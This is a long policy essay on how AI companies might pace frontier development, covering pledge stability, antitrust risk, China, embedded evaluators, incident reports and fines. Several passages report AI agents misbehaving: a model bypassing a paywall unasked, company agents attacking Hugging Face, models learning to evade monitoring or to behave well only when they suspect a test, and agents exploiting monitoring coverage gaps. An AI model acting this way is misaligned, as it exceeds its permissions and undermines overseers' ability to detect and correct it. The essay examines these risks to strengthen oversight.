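The more companies sign a pledge, the more likely it is that at least one will break it. If each company independently has a 95% chance of keeping the pledge, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90% for two companies and about 77% for the five frontier developers that signed the White House Accord. Retaliation also becomes less targeted, because if one of the five cheats and the other four resume racing, those four hurt each other as well as the cheat.

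A race that might end soon weakens the threat of retaliation. A company with a monthly d of 0.95 would keep the pledge as long as rivals noticed a breach within 13 months, because 0.95^13 is just above 0.5. If there were also a 10% chance each month that the race ends and the payoffs stop, the company's effective d would fall to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and rivals would have to notice within four months. If everyone knew the final month in advance, no one would have a reason to keep the pledge in that month, so no one would have a reason to keep it in the month before, and so on back to the start.

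Recursive self-improvement could also produce a single winner, if the first company to achieve it improves its models too fast for anyone to catch up. A secret breach would be worth far more than 5 in that case. If it were worth 21 per period, the condition would become d^k ≥ (21 − 3)/(21 − 1) = 0.9, and if discovery took three periods, d would have to be at least about 0.97. Retaliation might also come too late to matter. A pledge meant to prevent recursive self-improvement is therefore weakest when companies believe they are close to achieving it.

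A law can change the payoffs directly. In the original game, an expected penalty of more than 2 per period would make cheating unprofitable even for a company that gave no weight to future payoffs. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so hidden use weakens a law too.

### What the companies and their staff asked for

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI down. They argued in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow down together.

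Many of the signatories were senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. That makes the statement better evidence of what the companies would accept, but weaker evidence of staff pressure on their employers. The companies also gave up little, because the statement called for tools without committing anyone to use them.

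John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly because it would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. This could raise each company's estimate of p in the version of the game where companies need reassurance. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

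The chief executives followed on September 12, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Musk's support was the biggest surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the companies needed to pace the frontier. That evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was right but the details needed working through.

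None of the three replies specified a rate, a waiting period or a date. Altman did announce one costly decision: OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, partly because it had too much safety work to do. That might reduce pressure from investors, but it doesn't limit what OpenAI does with its models.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied late that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance by getting rules that keep smaller competitors out.

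Sacks had a point, because nothing stopped either company from delaying its own research. But an honest company in the game above would also refuse to slow down alone, so refusal by itself isn't evidence of bad faith. A better test is whether a company takes the steps it can take alone without losing too much to rivals. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which it adopted eleven weeks later, is a small step of this kind, though a company that mainly wanted to limit its losses to rivals might also have chosen a short wait.

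### When a joint slowdown becomes illegal

If the companies took up Sacks's challenge together, they could face an antitrust case. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few types as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

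The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The table compares three versions of such a scheme with a pause required by law.

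| Arrangement | Who pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Only those that choose to | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | The company that failed and developers of similar models | Moderate, because one company's failure still limits another's output |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | All signatories with affected models | High, because a court could condemn it per se |
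| A statute requires the pause | Every developer the law covers | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Companies therefore face a tradeoff between legal safety and a reliable pledge. A pledge holds better if companies monitor each other, report breaches quickly and punish them, but Felstead points out that these features would also help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague joint statement is safer in court but does less to stop companies from cheating.

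The legality of a joint waiting period for internal research would be less clear-cut than that of a pause. Every company could keep selling its products and release the new model immediately, so its lawyers could argue that the agreement didn't limit output. Plaintiffs could answer that slower research means worse products for customers later. No court has decided whether an agreement to delay using a model for research is illegal per se, and a company might not want to be the test case, because a company that loses an antitrust suit can owe three times the damage it caused.

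### Safety as a defence

The companies would presumably argue that they slowed down to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* in 1978. The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from bidding against one another on price, which the society argued would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

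This is bad news for companies that want to agree to slow down because the race is dangerous. Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A pause that began only after a particular model failed a test would also be narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered their bids in general. But the companies might have to spend years in court before learning whether a judge accepted these arguments.

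In 1969, the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four big American carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers had agreed to share their patents, with the stated aim of speeding up work on a public problem. According to the government, they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to install it only on dates that suited all of them. They settled the same year without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a court order against such agreements.

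The carmakers allegedly delayed a remedy, whereas the AI companies would be delaying a possible danger. That difference is large morally but may matter less legally, since in both cases competitors would have agreed on when to introduce a technology. Because the carmakers settled, there was no ruling on whether a better motive would have protected them from liability. Still, the case shows why enforcers distrust competitors who cooperate in the name of public welfare.

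### The lawsuit over the September statements

Six days after the chief executives endorsed Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI). In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their argument that this would give paying subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

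The plaintiffs rely on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and write that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

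The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. Four executives endorsed the same general idea, but their public statements didn't commit any company to a particular delay. The weeks of private work might matter more if the companies discussed when to train or release models, but the complaint contains no evidence that they did. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under the 1978 ruling they may not need to. Even a weak case can discourage a company from putting a real commitment in writing.

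### Does safety work need an exemption?

Altman and Amodei disagree less than the lawsuit suggests. Altman welcomed a federal framework for safety standards but said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also promised to follow Anthropic in accepting embedded evaluators, which each company can do alone. Amodei wrote only that "some forms of coordination" that would help with pacing are legally challenging and need government support.

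Companies can share ways of testing for dangerous abilities without agreeing to limit anything, and a court would probably judge that under the rule of reason. An agreement that no one will use a new model for research for 60 days is legally riskier because it limits what companies do. The White House Accord avoids that added risk because it requires controls and audits but no slowdown. OpenAI also doesn't rely on voluntary work alone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements three days before Amodei's essay appeared.

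The companies can reduce the legal risk in several ways, and the quickest may be to ask the antitrust agencies about a specific plan. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) an advisory opinion, stating whether the agency expects to challenge the plan. Even if the agency does not expect to challenge it, customers and state attorneys general can still sue. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

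The agencies could also publish general guidance. They opened an inquiry into collaborations among competitors on February 23, 2026. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry because cooperation can sometimes make markets more competitive. Felstead wants the guidance to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pausing arrangement. Under that rule, the companies could defend their reasons for pausing, though the 1978 ruling would still limit which reasons counted.

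Congress could go further and create a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which cooperation is legal. An article in Lawfare suggests copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. This would work well for warnings about dangerous model behaviour, but it would not be enough for a waiting period, because companies would have to agree to pause, not just share information.

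Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, although he considers it the least likely in the near term. Such a statute has a clear advantage over a joint pledge in one respect, because companies are generally free to lobby together for it even if they could not lawfully agree to the same rule in a private contract.

### The case against an exemption

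The Trump administration has been hostile to an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones stop competing with each other. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, calls his remarks the first public sign of how the administration saw Amodei's proposal.

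Outside critics share some of this suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which is considerably more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Permission to follow one public, independently checked waiting period gives companies little opportunity to fix prices, but a broad exemption could let them compare release plans and divide up the market.

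The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly rejected an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another objected to letting antitrust agencies weigh safety against competition, because that is beyond their expertise and could invite other political goals into antitrust cases. These are good reasons to keep the decision away from antitrust officials, and they are also reasons for Congress to decide how fast AI companies may go. Guidance, which most of the experts preferred, leaves that decision to the companies.

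### Competition from China

Even if the American companies made a lawful agreement and none of them broke it, they would still have rivals abroad. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more, he writes, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and threaten national security. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argue that a slowdown helps adversaries who don't have the same concerns.

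Like a pledge, a law passed by Congress cannot make a laboratory in Beijing wait. Governments do have tools that companies lack, such as export controls on chips and treaty negotiations. But companies can drop a pledge more easily if a foreign rival catches up, while a statute without a waiver provision can take months or years to amend.

If American companies are six months ahead and Chinese developers keep moving at today's American pace, a rule that slows American progress by a third would shrink the lead by four months a year and eliminate it after 18 months. A six-month lead would be long enough for the delay of roughly four months that Gould and Bostock estimated for a 60-day wait, but not for the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for, unless China slowed down too.

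Internal deployment makes the American lead over China hard to measure. Outsiders can compare released models, but companies in both countries may have better ones that they use only internally. An American company could claim that a Chinese rival was close behind, and the public would have trouble checking. Theft of the best American model's weights could also quickly erase most of the lead that was supposed to allow a slowdown.

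The reply to the China argument is that a lead is valuable partly because it gives the leader time to be careful. A company six months ahead can spend three months studying a model before using it to build the next one, and still be ahead. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. This is convincing if the delay is short and the lead is real. It becomes less convincing as companies use up their lead, because they will have less time left if a more dangerous model comes later.

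An agreement with China would ease the limit that competition places on joint restraint, and ABC News reports that Amodei outlines three versions. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. A speed limit would be harder to verify than a cap on missiles, which inspectors could count, because each country would need to know what models were doing inside the other's data centres.

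## How outsiders can find out what happens inside a company

An American regulator can demand documents from a company in California, but it cannot see what the company's models are doing. Outsiders have to rely on the company's own reports, outside audits, evaluators embedded in the company, incident reports, whistleblowers and records of computing use. Most of these reveal only what the company has noticed or agreed to disclose. Embedded evaluators can see the most, but Anthropic and OpenAI both control their evaluators' access and can keep some of their evidence from the public.

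### Company risk reports

A risk report can draw on evidence that nobody outside the company has, such as how staff use a new model from day to day. But the company chooses and interprets that evidence. The confidential quarterly summaries that California requires have the same weakness.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) agreed, partly because of its own tests of the model, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. The report relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, as METR noted, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Even a random sample of 16 would prove little. If all 16 had answered that the model could not do a researcher's job, as many as 17% of all staff might still have disagreed, since the chance of drawing 16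 such answers in a row would then be 0.83^16, or about 5%.

In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. That is less than two, but readers of the public version could not have known how close it was.

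METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15.

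### Outside audits

An outside auditor can catch a company's mistakes, but only within the terms the company sets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms it used before it began embedding assessors. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI offered to pay them regardless of their results, and some declined the money. By default, they tested models that OpenAI meant to release, and the sample contract treated unreleased models and their outputs as confidential. A tester who found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI used only internally would have needed the company's permission to tell anyone.

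Anthropic's older terms for outside reviewers were also strict. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact their review. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Still, the power to veto makes a favourable review less convincing, because readers cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared.

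Audits can also cover internal use directly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. METR assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies and could compare four competitors, which an evaluator inside one company cannot do. But the assessment covered only one month, and a company can train or deploy a much more dangerous model the month after an audit ends.

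### METR's place inside Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. An evaluator needs to be inside the company to check those procedures.

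In September 2026, Amodei promised to give evaluators continuing access to the company. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools. Under Amodei's plan, such evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. This scope suits internal deployment well, because an evaluator with that access could notice if staff began using a new model for capability research on the third day of Anthropic's 14-day wait.

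Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own results and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information, but METR can disclose that Anthropic required redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this kind of work, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. They have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. It is right, because an evaluator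 that hopes to renew a contract has a reason to go easy on its client.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the stricter rules for accountants, who cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

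Gyges is right about METR's authority, since no law requires Anthropic to keep METR on its premises. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to judge. Gyges wrote in mid-September, before METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August report. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It published the criticism anyway, but a less established evaluator might not.

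### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's largest assessment at Anthropic so far. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

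METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate relied on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

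METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. This was well short of full recursive self-improvement, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it might soon be able to.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow research down. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further. That conclusion bears directly on how close runaway self-improvement might be,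 but readers have to trust METR on it.

Anthropic said it withheld the evidence because it could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious concern, since showing rivals how to automate research would make the race worse. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from the public. Anthropic could have shown it to a government agency required to keep it secret, so that other experts could check METR's judgement. They might still have disagreed, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

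The assessment took eleven weeks, far longer than Anthropic's 14-day wait and somewhat longer than a 60-day one. An equally thorough study of each new model would therefore need a wait of about 90 days. Evaluators already inside the company might work faster because they would not have to learn its systems each time.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but he welcomes the work and thinks the programme may well satisfy the audit requirement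 in the White House Accord.

Each assessor has its own assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at training, tests and internal deployment. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

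METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on another assessment of the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. In an earlier three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the version OpenAI had used up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. METR could check the fixes during the second assessment.

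The nonprofit Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Transluce's staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff and any request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, and it will report which requests OpenAI declined.

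Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it discovers that one of them deceives its supervisors. This is the most damaging restriction in the pilot, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, so a few people outside management will learn them.

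Apollo's terms are looser on this point, since one of its two public reports will cover internal deployment. But Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

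### How this compares with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has long stationed examiners at the largest ones. Federal law allows them to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank that dislikes their findings cannot send them away, and the regulator can order it to change its practices.

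| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Examiners at a large national bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | An agreed set of models, tests and records | All of the bank's affairs |
| Length | Continuing | Six weeks, with a follow-up intended in early 2027 | Continuing |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | Transluce takes no payment | Banks, through fees that the regulator sets |
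| Publication | METR publishes, with redactions that Anthropic requires | Transluce publishes, but nothing about internal-only models | Examination reports are confidential |
| Who can end the access | Anthropic | It lapses unless OpenAI agrees to renew it | Congress, by changing the law |

Banks also pay for their own supervision, but they cannot choose a cheaper or friendlier supervisor by withholding the fee. A compulsory charge on AI companies could fund evaluators in the same way, which would be close to the government funding Anthropic says it prefers.

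METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can tell the public what it concludes. An examiner's findings normally stay between the regulator and the bank. Confidentiality makes sense for banks because news of a weakness can start a run, and it works because the regulator can act without public pressure. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so most of its power comes from publicity, and redactions weaken it more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

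Bank supervisors have sometimes failed to use their legal authority. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, who had not forced it to fix the problems in time. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had assigned to Goldman Sachs, alleged that the Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But her secret recordings, which journalists published in 2014, showed that colleagues were reluctant to confront the bank. A law that keeps evaluators inside an AI company would not make them willing to challenge people they see every day.

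### Incident reports

An incident report can reveal details of internal use that a company would otherwise have no reason to mention. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic confirmed in the autumn of 2026 that Claude, without being asked to, had bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia during an internal statistics project. Outsiders learned from this case that Anthropic used Claude for such projects and that the model could reach real websites as it worked.

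But a company can report only the incidents it detects, and OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A low number of reported incidents may mean that the models behave well or that nobody is monitoring them. Companies with better monitoring may even report more incidents than careless ones, so ranking companies by the number they report would penalize careful monitoring.

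Training can also make the numbers misleading. Suppose monitoring software flags agents that copy passwords, and the company trains its next model to avoid the flagged behavior. The model might learn not to copy passwords, or to copy them in ways the software misses. The number of reports would fall in both cases. METR therefore recommends that evaluators study both a company's internal incidents and whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

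### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. Employees were the source for Fortune's 2024 story that OpenAI had not given its safety team the computing power it had promised. They may also know about a dangerous use before it causes harm, whereas an incident report comes afterwards.

California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities. SB 53 adds protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. An engineer who runs research agents and sees them evading supervision may not qualify for this added protection. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers.

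Kwon and Casper list the lack of whistleblower protection as a gap in New York's RAISE Act. The state's general labour law partly fills this gap by protecting employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. But it covers only reports of breaches, and it is unclear how far, if at all, the act applies to internal research.

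An employee's legal protection for reporting a broken promise can depend on where the company made the promise. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its safety framework, breaking it would violate SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. An employee could then safely report the breach to the state. If the wait appeared only in an essay by the chief executive, breaking it might violate no law, and an employee who reported it could have little protection. The California laws protect reports to the authorities, not to journalists, so the people who spoke to Fortune could not have counted on that protection.

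Contracts can discourage staff from speaking even when the law protects them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it. Whistleblowing may also become rarer if AI agents do most of the research and a small team supervises them, because few people would know enough to report a problem and the company could easily guess who had reported it.

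### Records of computing use

Every experiment uses chips, so a company's computing records can show when a model began running, how many copies ran and how much computing power went to research. Large amounts of computing are hard to hide from someone who can inspect the data centre's logs. An inspector could find, for instance, that a company had run thousands of copies of a new model during a waiting period. The records would not necessarily show what the copies were doing, so the inspector would also have to read some of their work to tell safety research from capability research.

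Computing records can also change how outsiders interpret other evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. In his model, progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If AI doubles the labour but computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its computing power, the factor is 2, and an outsider who doesn't know about the extra computing power could easily credit AI with the whole speed-up.

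Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its computing power as its researchers became more productive. Allowing for such an expansion reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. But this argument infers the expansion from an incentive, and the company's own data on research computing would be much better evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but training a finished model is a separate use of chips from running the experiments that lead up to it.

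METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety research. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been innocent, such as the difficulty of classifying the research. But a cap on capability research would depend on this kind of check, and the episode shows that a company can withdraw it during an assessment.

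### What a useful disclosure would contain

Charnock and colleagues divide the information that companies should disclose about internal deployments into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Some of it could go into public documents, such as the system cards that companies publish with new models. The rest could go into private reports to regulators under the laws of California, New York and the EU.

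The table gives a sample disclosure in those categories. The company and all the figures are invented.

| Category | Sample disclosure |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | The model completes half of research tasks that take a skilled person 30 hours. The previous model managed 12-hour tasks. |
| Usage | Training ended on March 1. Since March 15, about 2,000 agents have written training code and run experiments, taking 10 million actions a month. They can start training runs but cannot change the monitoring software. |
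| Safety mitigations | Monitoring software checks 96% of the agents' actions. In a drill, it caught 170 of 200 planted attacks. |
| Governance | The head of research approved the use on March 14. The head of safety objected to letting agents start training runs, and a board committee reviewed the objection. |

The dates show that the company kept to a 14-day wait, and an evaluator could compare them with the computing records. The monitoring figures are less reassuring, because the software does not cover 4% of actions, or 400,000 a month, and it missed 15% of the planted attacks. A harmful action at a random moment would therefore escape notice with a probability of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.15 = 0.184, or about 18%. An agent with information about which actions are not covered could escape notice more often. Outsiders could learn none of this if the company wrote only that it "monitors internal agents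 closely."

The governance entry is valuable because it records a disagreement. If an agent later misused a training run, everyone could see that someone had warned about it and who had overruled the warning. A company would be reluctant to publish that, which is a good reason to have a regulator or an embedded evaluator read the private version.

Charnock and colleagues also analyse the risks of disclosure. Details of the monitoring gap could help a thief or a misaligned agent, so the company should give them only to people who can keep them secret. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR has also warned that companies that must disclose the risks they find may avoid looking for them. METR suggests sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. A rule could also discourage deliberate ignorance by specifying which tests a company must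 run and requiring it to report any it skips.

### When a model suspects a test

The capability and monitoring figures in such a disclosure come from tests, and a model may suspect that it is being tested. Apollo Research lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among the three main limitations of testing only the finished model. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good results reveal little about how it will behave in ordinary work, though suspecting a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better.

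We can learn little from how often a model suspects a test during actual tests unless we also know how often it does so during real work. Suppose a model suspected a test in 95% of actual tests and in 90% of its ordinary internal tasks. Suspicion would be only 0.95/0.90 = 1.06 times as common in tests, so the model could barely tell tests from real work, and its good behaviour in tests would probably carry over. If it suspected a test in only 5% of ordinary tasks, suspicion would be 19 times as common in tests, and the model could easily behave well in tests alone.

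Only someone who can read the records of a model's work inside a company can measure how often the model suspects it is being tested during that work. An outside tester who receives only the finished model can't do this, but METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI might be able to. Even they would depend on the model writing down its suspicions, and a model could learn to leave them out.

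## What a breach can cost

A company that skips a waiting period gets to use its best model early, and it may decide that this is worth the punishment even if an evaluator notices. Fines under the American state laws on AI are small enough to make that an easy decision. The European Union can fine far more, but it may have no authority over internal research. The most serious legal threat to internal use so far comes from much older laws on deception and public nuisance, which let a judge order a company to change its conduct. California used them against OpenAI in November 2026.

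### Fines under the AI laws

| Law | Maximum fine | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
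| EU AI Act, banned practices such as inferring workers' emotions | 7% of worldwide annual revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher | National authorities |

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a large developer can be fined if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, so an employee or rival who discovers a breach has to persuade the state to act. The section doesn't include a power to stop the conduct.

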